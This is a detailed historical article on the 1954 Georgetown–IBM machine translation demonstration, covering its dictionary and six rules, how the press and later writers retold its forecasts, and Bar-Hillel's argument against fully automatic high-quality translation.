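# The 1954 Georgetown–IBM translation demonstration and its critics

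## What was demonstrated in January 1954, and how did the program work?

The Georgetown–IBM demonstration of 7 January 1954 was the first public showing of machine translation, the use of a computer program to translate text from one human language to another. At the New York headquarters of International Business Machines (IBM), an IBM 701 computer translated more than sixty short Russian sentences into English, using a dictionary of 250 entries and six rules. Linguists at Georgetown University in Washington had devised the rules. The demonstration made several front pages the next day, and research funding followed. Critics later cited it as an example of premature hope.

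### Background

In March 1947 Warren Weaver, director of natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation, wrote to the mathematician Norbert Wiener to ask whether a computer could be designed to translate, even if it handled only scientific material and did so inelegantly. Wiener thought the problems of meaning were too great, but Weaver persisted, and his memorandum of July 1949 set off the first American research, as the historian John Hutchins recounts in *First Steps in Mechanical Translation* (1997). The memorandum proposed, among other things, settling the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at its neighbours. In 1950 Abraham Kaplan of the RAND Corporation studied how many neighbours this required in mathematical texts. The 1954 program used about as much context as he judged most practical, which was one word on each side, or two where a neighbour was an article, preposition or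 conjunction.

Most early researchers assumed that machine translation would need human help. In 1950 Erwin Reifler, a scholar of Chinese at the University of Washington, proposed that one person should prepare the source text by marking which sense of a word the author meant (pre-editing), and that another should correct the machine's translation (post-editing). The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had appointed to survey the field, doubted that a pre-editor could foresee every difficulty of translating into another language, but he thought a post-editor was indispensable. Both men argued their case at the first conference on machine translation, which Bar-Hillel organised at MIT in June 1952. Hutchins's *Looking back to 1952* describes the conference.

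Leon Dostert came to that conference as a sceptic. He directed Georgetown's Institute of Languages and Linguistics and had set up simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials and the United Nations, which is why the organisers invited him. According to Ornstein (1955), in *Mechanical Translation*, he had written a talk full of doubts, but began to question them on the way and destroyed the script. He left convinced that further argument would settle little and that somebody had to build a small working system. Thomas J. Watson, the chairman of IBM and an old friend, agreed to help. Dostert gave most of the linguistic analysis to Paul Garvin, a Czech-born linguist at his institute. At IBM, Cuthbert Hurd, head of applied science, supervised the work, and the mathematician Peter Sheridan spent six months programming the scheme for the machine.

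Russian was the obvious choice. Physics Today's *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* (2017) cites a 1948 study in which Russian accounted for a third of all scientific papers in languages other than English. A year earlier, only 17 American high schools taught it. IBM's press release for the event, *701 Translator* (1954), explains that Dostert's group also favoured technical prose because technical words tend to have one specialised sense, which leaves less to guess.

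### The demonstration

An operator who knew no Russian punched each sentence onto cards in Latin letters, using Georgetown's own spelling scheme (*vyelyichyina*, for example, where a library would write *velichina*). The 701 read the cards and its printer produced the English. IBM gave the speed as six or seven seconds a sentence. Macdonald (1954), in *Language Translation by Machine*, put it at five to eight, and Ubell (1954), in *It's all done by machine*, his front-page report for the New York Herald Tribune, wrote that one sentence took nine. The press release also gave a figure of two and a half lines per second, but this is the printer's rated speed of 150 lines a minute. Ubell also reported that random errors shut the machine down twice, which IBM did not mention.

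The 701 cost about half a million dollars, was the size of a tennis court, and normally worked on problems such as rocket trajectories and weather forecasts. Sheridan's program had about 2,400 instructions and needed about 60,000 operations to translate each sentence. A month later, in the Globe and Mail's *Electronic Translations Possible in Five Years* (1954), he estimated that the machine could hold about 500 words, only twice as many as it already had.

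Before Sheridan programmed anything, Dostert and Garvin tested the scheme on government officials and others who knew no Russian, giving them Russian sentences, a set of dictionary cards and written instructions. According to Macdonald, they would arrive at the correct English after about five minutes. The design relied on Garvin having reduced the translation of these sentences to looking things up and following instructions, which required no understanding of Russian.

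### The dictionary and the six rules

Sheridan's own account of the programming, *Research in Language Translation on the IBM Type 701* (1955), is the fullest. It explains that each dictionary entry held a Russian item, one or two English equivalents, and up to three numbers called rule codes. Some items were whole words, and others were parts of words. Russian nouns and adjectives mark grammatical case by their endings, so Garvin split some of them into an ending and a stem, which gives the meaning. To look up a word, the program went to the section of the dictionary for its first letter and compared the spellings character by character. If it found no entry for the whole word, it took the longest stem that fitted and then searched for the remainder among the endings. It looked up every word in the sentence before it applied any rule.

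The first code on an entry determines which rule the program applies to it. The second and third codes are cues for neighbouring items. They have no effect on the entry that carries them and come into play only when a rule on a nearby word looks for them. In plain words, and with the numbering of the handout that Macdonald reprinted, the rules are these:

| Rule | First code | What the program checks | What it then does |
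|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | Does the preceding whole word have 21 as its third code? | If so, swaps the two words; if not, keeps the order. Uses the first English equivalent either way. |
| 2 | 121 | Is the second code of the following item 221 or 222? | 221: first equivalent. 222: second equivalent. Keeps the order. |
| 3 | 131 | Does the preceding word, or either part of it, have 23 as its third code? | If so, second equivalent, order kept. If not, first equivalent, order reversed. |
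| 4 | 141 | Is the second code of the preceding word 241 or 242? | 241: first equivalent. 242: second equivalent. Keeps the order. |
| 5 | 151 | Does the following word, or either part of it, have 25 as its third code? | If so, second equivalent; if not, first. Keeps the order. |
| 6 | none | Nothing | First equivalent, order kept. |

IBM's press release illustrates two of the rules. In *gyeneral mayor*, the second word has the code 110 and the first has 21, so Rule 1 swaps them to give "major general". The preposition *o* can mean "about" or "of". It has the code 141 and the noun before it, *nauka* ("science"), has 242, so Rule 4 gives "science of".

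Rule 3 deals mainly with endings. Where Russian has a case ending after the noun, English often has a preposition before it, so the rule prints a preposition before the noun. If the preceding word carries the code 23, English needs no further preposition, and the rule prints nothing for the ending.

### One sentence, entry by entry

Sheridan's example, which several magazines reprinted, was *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*. A dash marks an empty code.

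| Entry | English equivalents | Codes | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | –, –, – | Rule 6: "magnitude" |
| ugl- | coal / angle | 121, –, 25 | Rule 2 finds 222 on the ending -a and takes the second equivalent: "angle" |
| -a | of / (blank) | 131, 222, 25 | Rule 3 finds no 23 before it and puts "of" in front: "of angle" |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | –, –, – | Rule 6: "is determined" |
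| otnoshyenyi- | relation / the relation | 151, –, – | Rule 5 finds 25 on the ending of the next word, *dlyini*: "the relation" |
| -yem | by / (blank) | 131, –, – | Rule 3, no 23: "by the relation" |
| dlyin- | length | –, –, – | Rule 6: "length" |
| -i | of / (blank) | 131, –, 25 | Rule 3, no 23: "of length" |
| dug- | arc | –, –, – | Rule 6: "arc" |
| -i | of / (blank) | 131, –, 25 | Rule 3, no 23: "of arc" |
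| k | to / for | 121, –, 23 | Rule 2 finds 221 on *radyius-*: "to" |
| radyius- | radius | –, 221, – | Rule 6: "radius" |
| -u | to / (blank) | 131, –, – | Rule 3 finds 23 on *k* and prints nothing |

The printed sentence opens with "Magnitude of angle is determined" and ends with "by the relation of length of arc to radius." Without the 23 on *k*, the last step would have produced "to to radius". (Sheridan's wording of Rule 5 places the 25 in the second code, but his table and the handout both have it in the third.)

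Reporters liked the choice between "angle" and "coal" best. The genitives of Russian *ugol* (angle) and *ugol'* (coal) are *ugla* and *uglya*, which share the stem *ugl-* but have different endings. The ending *-a* carries the code 222, which selects "angle", and *-ya* carries 221, which selects "coal", as in another sentence from that day, "The quality of coal is determined by calory content." Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the most thorough reconstruction of the experiment, mistakenly gives the genitives as *ugola* and *ugolya* in a footnote, but the sentences in its appendix show the correct forms.

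The feat is smaller than it looked, because the ambiguity of *ugla* arises only when the dictionary cuts the word in two. No Russian reader has to choose between two meanings, and a dictionary of whole words would have required no choice. Harder cases did occur elsewhere in the set. The verb *stroyatsya* can mean "are constructed" or "line up", so Garvin assigned the code 241 to "roads" and "houses" and 242 to "troops", which let Rule 4 pick the sense that suited each noun.

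### Limits

The program did not identify nouns, verbs or subjects. Hutchins gives the example "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry." The dictionary had two equivalents for the Russian verb *yavlyayetsya*, "appears" and "constitutes". A grammarian would choose between them based on the subject, "science", but the program chose "constitutes" because the adjacent word, "compounds", carried the code 242.

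Each word kept the same tags in every sentence, so recombining the vocabulary produces errors. "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning" comes out correctly because *Vladyimyir* has the tag 241. In the entries that Garvin published in 1967, *boyets* ("fighter") has the tag 242. Replacing *Vladyimyir* with *boyets* gives a good Russian sentence, but Rule 4 then produces "Fighter constitutes for work late in the morning."

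Garvin acknowledged that the rules took cues only from adjacent items, chose between at most two equivalents, and could swap only two neighbouring items. Each case ending had a single preposition, the one he thought most frequent. Michael Zarechnak, a Georgetown colleague, added that the sentence set contained no questions, negatives or compound sentences, and that nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no articles, so the program supplied English ones to fit the chosen sentences. The dictionary stored some of them with their nouns, as in "the market" and "the demand". Rule 5 amounts to a guess that a noun takes "the" before a genitive, but "Magnitude" also precedes a genitive and gets no article, because its entry has only one form.

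Sheridan wrote that the method needed neither pre-editing nor post-editing. This is true in the narrow sense that nobody marked up the Russian or corrected the English. But Garvin and Dostert had picked the sentences and fitted the codes to them, which is a fair part of the work Reifler wanted a pre-editor to do.

### Was it rigged?

Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, reports that other researchers disliked seeing research conducted through newspapers and an unfinished system publicized, and that they thought some of the "translations" must have been stored whole in the computer's memory.

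Georgetown's defenders replied that the program ran, that it generated the English according to its rules, and that the rules had a basis in linguistics. Garvin added that the rules dealt with genuine decisions about word choice and word order. The defenders are right that the program did not use stored sentences. Sheridan describes a store of words, stems and endings, and readers can work through the example above by hand and get the same English.

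Hutchins accepts the defence only for the chemistry sentences. These follow a few patterns, such as "X is produced from Y by Z method", and adding a new substance would have required little more than a dictionary entry with suitable codes. In the general sentences, which the newspapers preferred, he finds entries and codes made for particular sentences. One of these sentences contains the gunnery term *ugol myesta tsyelyi*, literally "angle of place of target", which is "angle of site" in English. The program produces the English term because the stem *myest-* has the code 23, which makes the program print nothing for "target". Hutchins even accepts the charge that the program retrieved whole sentences from memory for this group, but his own worked examples, which build such sentences from separate entries, are evidence against it.

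"Tailored" is therefore about the right word for the demonstration, and "rigged" is too strong. The demonstration did not include a test on unfamiliar text. Sheridan worked out his programming assumptions on ten sentences and confirmed them on a larger sample. Macdonald says the input sentences stayed within the planned vocabulary and constructions. Neither of them, nor IBM, mentions a sentence that the Georgetown linguists had not prepared for. The run proved that a computer could carry out Garvin's rules, but it did not measure how well those rules would work on a page from a Russian chemistry journal.

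The full dictionary is lost, so it is now hard to establish how far the tailoring went. Garvin's 1967 article includes 137 of the entries, apparently from a later version, and 49 Russian sentences without their English translations. Newspapers and magazines of the time printed only twelve sentences in total. The 1966 report of the government committee ALPAC contains eleven more, which survive only in English. Hutchins used these sources to reconstruct a list of 65 sentences, or 61 after merging near-duplicates, and worked out much of the English himself from the rules.

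The 61 surviving sentences fit IBM's figure of "more than sixty", but the list may be incomplete. Macdonald's extract from the dictionary includes "attack", "objective", "officer" and "gun", which appear in none of these sentences, and Sheridan wrote of 200 sentences. The reconstructed English is also uncertain. Hutchins gives one sentence as "Fighter is prepared for battle." But Garvin's entries give the verb a second equivalent, "prepares self", which is selected by code 242 on "fighter", so the 701 more probably printed "Fighter prepares self for battle."

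## What did its makers predict, and is the usual retelling accurate?

The forecast that later writers hold against the demonstration was Dostert's, printed in IBM's press release. He predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence, interlingual meaning conversion by electronic process in ..." He was describing translation by computer, and by "functional areas" he seems to have meant subject fields. He assumed that researchers would begin with a separate dictionary for each technical field and use what they learned to tackle ordinary language later. To show why ordinary language was harder, IBM gave the example of "charleyhorse", an American word for a muscle cramp, whose meaning can't be worked out from "Charley" and "horse".

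Dostert also emphasised that nobody could yet "insert a Russian book at one end" and take an English one out at the other. He called the demonstration "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew in 1903. But elsewhere in the release, IBM called the result "an unqualified success", and Dostert considered it "definitely established" that electronic translation was feasible. The Kitty Hawk comparison was modest about scale, but it implied that the central problem had been solved, as the Wrights had solved that of powered flight, and that what remained was to go further. A demonstration on prepared sentences could not show that Garvin's six rules had done this for translation.

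Dostert's five years ended in January 1959. In the preceding months, Bar-Hillel had visited almost every major American research centre, and his survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), describes a field without a working system. Most groups had accepted, some very reluctantly, that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not near. He thought a future commercial service in which people corrected the machine's output had a serious chance. According to the National Academies' 1966 ALPAC report, Georgetown first tried to produce useful output in 1962 and had to resort to post-editing. The committee concluded that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text".

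ALPAC counted only output that no person had edited. This is a fair test of Dostert's forecast, because he wrote in 1955 that he wanted clear output needing no more than the stylistic revision a human translation gets. By that test the forecast failed on both dates, for Russian alone as well as for "several languages". Dostert wrote "may well be", so he didn't promise anything, but he badly misjudged the difficulty. The result still hadn't been achieved seven years after the later date.

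### The other forecasts

Dostert and Hurd made further predictions on the day, some probably in answer to reporters' questions. *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954), the New York Times's front-page report, contains most of their predictions about machines and other languages.

| Forecast | Reported by | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 rules will be enough for scientific writing, or for 20,000 words | IBM, Ubell | No date | Wrong |
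| Georgetown will complete the linguistic side of the system | Plumb | 3–5 years | Missed |
| Machines will read printed Russian, without punched cards | Ubell | 3–5 years | Missed |
| IBM will have a machine designed for translation | Plumb | 3–5 years | Met in 1959, by another route |
| German and French will follow, then other languages "at will" | Plumb | After Russian | Did not happen this way |
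| Simpler and cheaper machines than the 701 will do the work | Ubell | No date | Right in the long run |

Nobody published the reasoning behind the estimate of 100 rules, and Hutchins doubts that anyone can now tell how confident Dostert was in it. Ornstein repeated the estimate in *Science* as late as October 1955. Going from 250 entries to 20,000 multiplies the dictionary by 80, but going from six rules to 100 multiplies the rules by only about 17, so most new words would have to use existing rules. IBM added that the first six would "remain basic" however many others joined them. But when the full project began, Georgetown's own researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and decided not to continue with it. By January 1957 four groups were competing there with different methods, and the later work had no connection with the 1954 program.

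The lack of a print reader mattered because punching Russian text onto cards by hand was expensive. Bar-Hillel cites estimates of a quarter to half a cent per word for punching, against one to three cents for human translation. At half a cent, punching alone would cost between a sixth and a half of what a translator charged. A print reader might have been ten times cheaper than a typist, but in 1960 he still listed a reliable one among the things that would "have to become available".

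Hurd's forecast was more accurate than the others, though partly by luck. He told Plumb that IBM would now design a translating machine, but by October 1955 Ornstein reported only that the company was considering one and could not proceed without further specifications from Georgetown. In 1959 the US Air Force installed a special-purpose translating machine from IBM. Its central part, a photographic disc that stored the dictionary, originated in a June 1953 Navy contract with a Los Angeles firm, seven months before the demonstration. Gilbert King, who led the work there, moved to IBM in 1958 and continued it. The machine had a dictionary of 65,000 words, and typists still had to copy the Russian onto punched cards. The hardware therefore arrived roughly on time, but without the linguistic system that Georgetown was meant to have finished for it.

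The idea in 1954 was that a new language would need little more than a new set of cards. When Georgetown worked on French, however, A. F. R. Brown developed the program from scratch, working out procedures on one sentence and then testing them on the next.

The claims about memory conflicted from the start. Plumb saw "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the 701 could store, and Hurd told him it had room for about a million five-letter words. Sheridan estimated 500 words. Hurd may have been counting everything that would fit on magnetic tape, while Sheridan may have been counting only what the program could search in a reasonable time.

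### What the newspapers made of it

Dostert had spoken of several languages, but Ubell wrote that the scientists hoped to see machines "freely translating all languages" within a few years. *Robot translates nimbly* (Kenny, 1954), in the Christian Science Monitor, presented this as an expectation, saying that IBM and Georgetown foresaw "a number of 'brains' translating all languages with equal aplomb and dispatch." Both reporters attribute the idea to the organisers, so somebody may have said something like it at the demonstration. But Kenny's article appeared three days after Ubell's, so he may also have taken the idea from Ubell. *'Robot Brain' Translates Russian into King's English* (Gabbett, 1954), in the Washington Times-Herald, described an "incredible robot" with "superhuman speed".

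Yet Kenny and Gabbett both quote Dostert's forecast word for word, along with his caution about books. The exaggeration is in their own sentences, and a reader of either article could have corrected it from the quotations further down.

Ubell is also the source of the most ambitious example. He wrote that the machine would eventually translate from Russian the sentence "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework", and would choose the right meanings of "taxi" and "apron". Hutchins (2004) attributed this forecast to Dostert, but in his later and longer paper he decided that it was probably the journalist's own, because no other newspaper reported it. The example supports his second view. The double meanings are in the English words, and Russian has different words for a cook's apron and an airfield's, so a machine translating from Russian would not have to choose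 between them. Dostert and Garvin are therefore unlikely to have picked it to illustrate their problem.

Some of the press was cautious early on. Newsweek found the input "disappointingly slow", and the Science News Letter thought machine translation would have no practical value until machines could read print. On 13 January an editorial in the Monitor pointed out that a language has several hundred thousand words and wondered whether the translations would be stiff. It also predicted that the world would still need many linguists. In February Macdonald called the demonstration "simply a trial", though one full of promise.

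Ornstein gave the fullest correction in October 1955. He wrote that the publicity had created the false impression that the problems "had largely been solved". He considered the translation of a whole scientific book "still distant" and doubted that a machine would ever translate fiction. He added that Dostert kept using the Kitty Hawk comparison to restrain the enthusiasm. Ornstein's correction had limited effect. Two months later, in *Mechanical World*, Schweisheimer (1955) was still repeating Dostert's statements of January 1954 unchanged.

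Dostert sometimes exaggerated too. In his 1955 account of the experiment, he wrote that it had produced "spontaneous, authentic, and clear translation" and had not confirmed the need for pre-editing or post-editing. He also presented the six rules as general operations, with symbols for inversion, choice, omission and insertion, and discussed a core syntax that several languages might share. Hutchins judges that these claims had little foundation, which seems right, since Garvin had fitted the codes to the sentences. Dostert's 1954 predictions had been too optimistic, but his overstatement of what the demonstration had established is harder to excuse, because he knew how he and Garvin had prepared it.

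### Money and growth

The demonstration succeeded in raising money, which Hutchins believes was probably Dostert's more important aim. The Central Intelligence Agency, whose director Allen Dulles was a friend of Dostert's, paid for a full Russian–English project at Georgetown. It sent the money through the National Science Foundation, about $400,000 over three years at first and nearly $1.5 million later. With more than twenty researchers, the group became the largest in the United States and probably in the world.

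The field grew at the same time. Bar-Hillel estimated that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. All the part-time effort added up to about three full-time workers, and spending that year came to about $10,000. For 1958, he estimated the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and spending of $3 million, half of it in the United States. A conference in Moscow in May 1958 drew 347 people from 79 institutions.

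It is less clear how much of this growth the demonstration caused. A survey for the US Army, Reitwiesner (1958), notes that several organisations took up the subject after the announcement, and Hutchins credits it with stimulating new work in America, Britain and Italy. But a Defense Department official had already told the 1952 conference that government money was likely. In London, A. D. Booth's group at Birkbeck College got its money in 1955 from the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity. The Soviet case is stronger evidence of influence. Dmitrij Panov, who directed the Institute of Scientific Information in Moscow, apparently saw the program run in New York early in 1954. His survey of the field that October led to Soviet support for research, and by 1956 his colleagues had a small English–Russian system of their own.

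The demonstration surprised other researchers, many of whom first learned from the newspapers that Dostert was working on translation. According to Hutchins, this convinced them that personal contacts were no longer enough to keep up with each other's work, and two researchers at MIT founded a journal, *Mechanical Translation*, in March 1954 to record progress. Booth, in *The History and Recent Progress of Machine Translation*, dismissed the "spectacularly publicized experiment" as apparently an isolated one, because the group had published so little since. He had to add a footnote when Georgetown began to circulate reports. Booth was a competitor, and in the same article he claimed to have had the original idea of machine translation, but his complaint about publication was reasonable. Sheridan's detailed account of the program appeared only in 1955, and Garvin's dictionary entries only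 in 1967.

### The "solved problem"

Many later accounts state the forecast more strongly than Dostert did. The website History of Information reports that some participants claimed machine translation would be "a solved problem" within three to five years. A course page, *Overly Optimistic AI Claims*, attributes the same prediction to "researchers" at the demonstration. An essay that The Wire Science reprinted from Slate's Future Tense series goes further, saying that a Georgetown–IBM team predicted translation programs "would be perfected" in that time.

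These versions are right that the organisers themselves set a date three to five years away and missed it. The reporting of 1954 also gives them some support. If the Georgetown scholars believed, as Plumb wrote, that they could complete the linguistic side of the system in three to five years, then "solved" is not a wild paraphrase. But neither IBM's release nor the reports by Plumb, Ubell, Kenny and Gabbett use the phrase. The closest wording from the period is Ornstein's "largely been solved", and he was describing a mistaken impression.

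The retellings leave out "may well be", the restriction to important fields, and the statement that machines could not yet translate whole books. They also turn "five, perhaps three" into an even range, although Dostert estimated five and offered three as a hopeful possibility. Finally, they attribute his forecast to a team. For example, CIO's *Computerized language translation started 58 years ago* quotes the forecast and the caution exactly but replaces Dostert's name with IBM's.

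Hutchins, who assembled most of the evidence, does this himself to some extent. He writes that people expected systems "capable of translating almost everything" within five years, and follows this with Dostert's sentence, which claims much less. Kenny's line about all languages would have been better evidence. Elsewhere in the paper, Hutchins does say that Dostert and Garvin presented the program as a first effort and not even as a prototype. He mainly criticizes the funders, who he thinks accepted optimistic predictions far too uncritically.

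Other famous forecasts have been distorted in the same way. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources of many early AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project and found that people commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best known. The Wire Science essay lists his two main examples next to the 1954 forecast. Herbert Simon did write that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in several kinds of job. Marvin Minsky denied having told *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Dostert's case is more like Simon's, because the quotation is genuine but its context is missing. Muehlhauser does not attribute all early optimism to inaccurate retelling, however. Simon also said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion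 within ten years, and the original context does not soften that prediction.

Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. Dostert made his forecast two years before the Dartmouth College conference that launched AI research, so it became an AI prediction only in later writers' accounts. The short history in *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) leaves him out. It goes straight from letters written in 1947 to the ALPAC report, which "in many accounts" led to the first AI winter, a period of reduced funding.

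A group at Georgetown did make a claim as strong as the one in the retellings, but only towards the end of the decade. Bar-Hillel reported that one of the four groups there considered fully automatic, high-quality translation from Russian attainable in the near future. He offered to produce Russian sentences, from published texts if the group preferred, that its program would turn into gibberish or, worse, into plausible English with the wrong meaning.

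## Why did Bar-Hillel call the goal unattainable, and was he right?

Ariadne Lukjanow led the Georgetown group that Bar-Hillel challenged. Her team had sorted the Russian words in its chemical texts into some 300 classes of meaning, and claimed that this gave each sentence a single, adequate translation. Bar-Hillel missed the group's recent demonstration, but he learned that it had prepared most of the material beforehand, much as the 1954 team had done. When the group ran a text it had only partly prepared, the English was sometimes ungrammatical and contained one or two serious errors. Bar-Hillel said that the group could fairly test its claim by translating a large and varied body of text chosen by an outsider, or by publishing the whole program, but it had done neither. He also believed he could show, without seeing the program, that the claim was false.

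According to the biographical entry *Bar-Hillel, Y*, he came from Vienna, emigrated in 1933 and studied at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where he became professor of logic and philosophy of science in 1961. He worked on machine translation at MIT from May 1951 to July 1953. By 1958 he was running a small group in Jerusalem that studied the theory of language, so unlike most of the people he criticised, he had no translation program to defend.

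### Doubts before the demonstration

Bar-Hillel surveyed the field for the 1952 conference in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*. He finished the survey in January 1952 and it appeared in 1953, though the journal gives its date as 1951. He already held that accurate, fully automatic translation was "not achievable in the foreseeable future", because no workable method existed for choosing between the meanings of a word. He thought a machine would need either the frequency of every sequence of two, three or more words, or a "learning" organ, which engineers had barely begun to develop.

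Bar-Hillel repeated this a year later for an audience of engineers. In *Machine Translation* (1953), he wrote that the goal would require storage for trillions of bits, programs that learn, or both. (A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, less than an ordinary laptop holds today.) He was still hopeful about the field and expected "substantial achievements" within a decade.

The demonstration made little difference to these views. Bar-Hillel mentioned it only in the last reference note of *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954). He wrote there that a sceptic would be convinced if a machine and a human editor produced a satisfactory translation of a lengthy article, with a real saving of human time. The demonstration used only sixty prepared sentences. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that he found the difficulties "enormous", though his own article ended on a hopeful note. In *The Future of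 Machine Translation* (1962), he said that the demonstration had proved nothing to the experts, but he credited it with bringing the Soviet Union into the field.

In 1952 Bar-Hillel said that fully automatic translation was a long way off, but by 1960 he was saying that it would never happen.

### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel called the goal fully automatic high quality translation, or FAHQT. "Fully automatic" meant that nobody prepared the text or corrected the output, and "high quality" meant as good as the work of an average qualified translator. He was "comparing averages only", because human translators make mistakes, some of which even a poor machine will avoid.

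Bar-Hillel wrote the first version of his argument, *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation*, for a conference in Paris in June 1959. In it, he challenged the experts in the room to show him where he was wrong. The version that became famous, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, is an appendix to his 1960 survey and makes the same argument a little more politely.

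The example is a four-sentence story in which a small boy called John looks for his toy box, finds it, and is very happy. The third sentence is "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing instrument and an enclosure where small children play. Anyone who knows English picks the enclosure without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer choose the enclosure, unless it was given an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

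The usual answer to the problem of ambiguous words in the 1950s was Weaver's, that enough neighbouring words make the meaning clear. Bar-Hillel agreed that this is true for intelligent readers, because authors write for them. The mistake was to assume that it is therefore true for a machine, which has the words but none of the knowledge that authors expect readers to have.

Here the reader relies on knowing that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Macklovitch (1995) added that storing objects' sizes would not be enough, because the program would also have to reason from them when one object is inside another.

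A pair of sentences that Bar-Hillel put in parentheses, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen," is a better example for this purpose than the story about John. In the story, "little" and "toy" are words that often appear in text about playpens, so a program that merely counted neighbouring words might choose the right meaning of "pen" without knowing anything about size. The paired sentences contain the same words, so any method that considers only which words are present must treat them alike and mistranslate one of them.

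When Bar-Hillel tried the argument on colleagues, they first asked why one could not give the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that the machine would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, which he called "utterly chimerical". The number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw these inferences when a person would.

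### The last 20 per cent

Bar-Hillel also tried to explain why so many capable people thought they were nearly finished. Suppose that each of the twenty words in a Russian sentence has two possible English equivalents. This allows 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, or about a million. A program then settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, so that 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 combinations remain. Going from a million to 81 looks like almost the whole job. But a fifth of the words are still undecided, and they are the difficult ones. (He used the figure of a million in 1959 and reduced it to tens of thousands in 1960 by assuming that some words have only one equivalent.)

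Bar-Hillel called this mistake the "80% fallacy", a phrase he took from William Bull and colleagues. The remaining 20 per cent, he wrote, would take many times the effort of the first 80, and a few per cent would never be achieved. He estimated that the methods of the time left at least five or six words undecided in an average scientific sentence. He admitted that he was being dogmatic, and he gave no measurements.

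When a program could not decide between equivalents for a word, it could print the most frequent one, producing a smooth text that was right perhaps 95 per cent of the time. Bar-Hillel thought this was dangerous because a reader could not tell which sentences belonged to the other 5 per cent. Specialised dictionaries carried the same risk. If a Russian word has one meaning in nearly every chemical paper, the dictionary will give only that meaning, and in the exceptional paper the output will make sense but be wrong, an error that even a post-editor may miss. He preferred visibly rough output that offered several equivalents wherever the program could not decide.

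Events soon supported Bar-Hillel. Anthony Oettinger, who ran a rival project at Harvard, described the system that King's group had built around its photographic dictionary. Its designers had allowed only one English equivalent for most Russian words to make the output look neater. Oettinger (1963) reported in *The State of the Art of Automatic Language Translation* that when a major potential user tested the system, readers were helpless wherever that equivalent was wrong. They had to find the original and consult a translator, which took more time and money than not using the machine.

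### What he wanted instead

Bar-Hillel advised giving up on full automation and working out the best division of labour between a machine and a post-editor. The typist who punched the Russian onto cards could also help, for example by marking which dots ended a sentence and which belonged to abbreviations, a task that was trivial for a person but hard for a program. Eventually the editor might not need to know Russian.

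Bar-Hillel thought that, with a concentrated effort, translation centres of this kind could be running within "three to five years", the same interval Dostert had given in 1954. This forecast failed too. In 1962 he wrote that no such combination was economically feasible yet. His own figures help explain why. He thought human editing was unlikely to cost less than half as much as human translation any time soon. Keypunching the Russian text could take the other half of a cheap translator's fee, which would leave nothing to pay for the machine.

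Bar-Hillel did not think readers could make do with unedited machine output, and he supported this with a calculation in his 1962 essay. A translator needs up to two hours for a page of a Russian scientific article. A machine needs about a minute and, by his estimate, costs about the same. But if the machine's version takes twelve minutes to read and the translator's takes six, a hundred readers lose ten hours to save the translator two. This conclusion depends on the number of readers. On the same figures, the machine's version would save time overall for any page with fewer than twenty readers, and he gave no reason to think a typical scientific page had more than that.

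### What the argument proves

The example shows that a translator sometimes needs knowledge that is not in the text, but not that a machine cannot have this knowledge. Bar-Hillel's wording shifts on this point. He begins the appendix by saying that FAHQT will not come "in the foreseeable future". A page later he says that no "imaginable" program can resolve the example, and then he again rules out the goal only for the foreseeable future. In the main survey he calls it unattainable "altogether". His evidence supports only the claim about the foreseeable future, since no program in 1960 contained information about the size of a playpen and nobody had a good plan for supplying such knowledge.

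Bar-Hillel's chair example does not show that the goal was unattainable. He pointed out that anyone who knows a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. No memory could store all these facts, but a computer can store the number eight and the elementary arithmetic needed to infer them. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might be able to make such inferences, but he knew of no way to make it draw them at the right moment. That was a hard unsolved problem, though he offered no reason to think it insoluble.

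His definition also raises a difficulty. Bar-Hillel said he did not know how often sentences like the one about the pen occur, and he was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he argued that as long as they sometimes occurred, any output of human quality would need a post-editor. This does not follow if one is "comparing averages only", because a machine that failed on every such sentence could still match the average translator by making fewer mistakes elsewhere. He could not rule that out without knowing how often such sentences occur.

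### Replies and second thoughts

Specialists at the time mostly attacked other parts of his case. Oettinger agreed with the main outlines of the criticism of FAHQT but did not share Bar-Hillel's fear that a usable grammar would need impossibly many rules. The Harvard grammar of English had shrunk from 3,500 rules to 2,100 while becoming more powerful, and Oettinger expected to bring it down to about 1,000. But his group's program found far more grammatical readings of ordinary sentences than anyone had expected, and it could not identify the intended one. Bar-Hillel's own example of this problem was the phrase "slow neutrons and protons", where deciding whether the protons are also slow requires knowledge of the physics.

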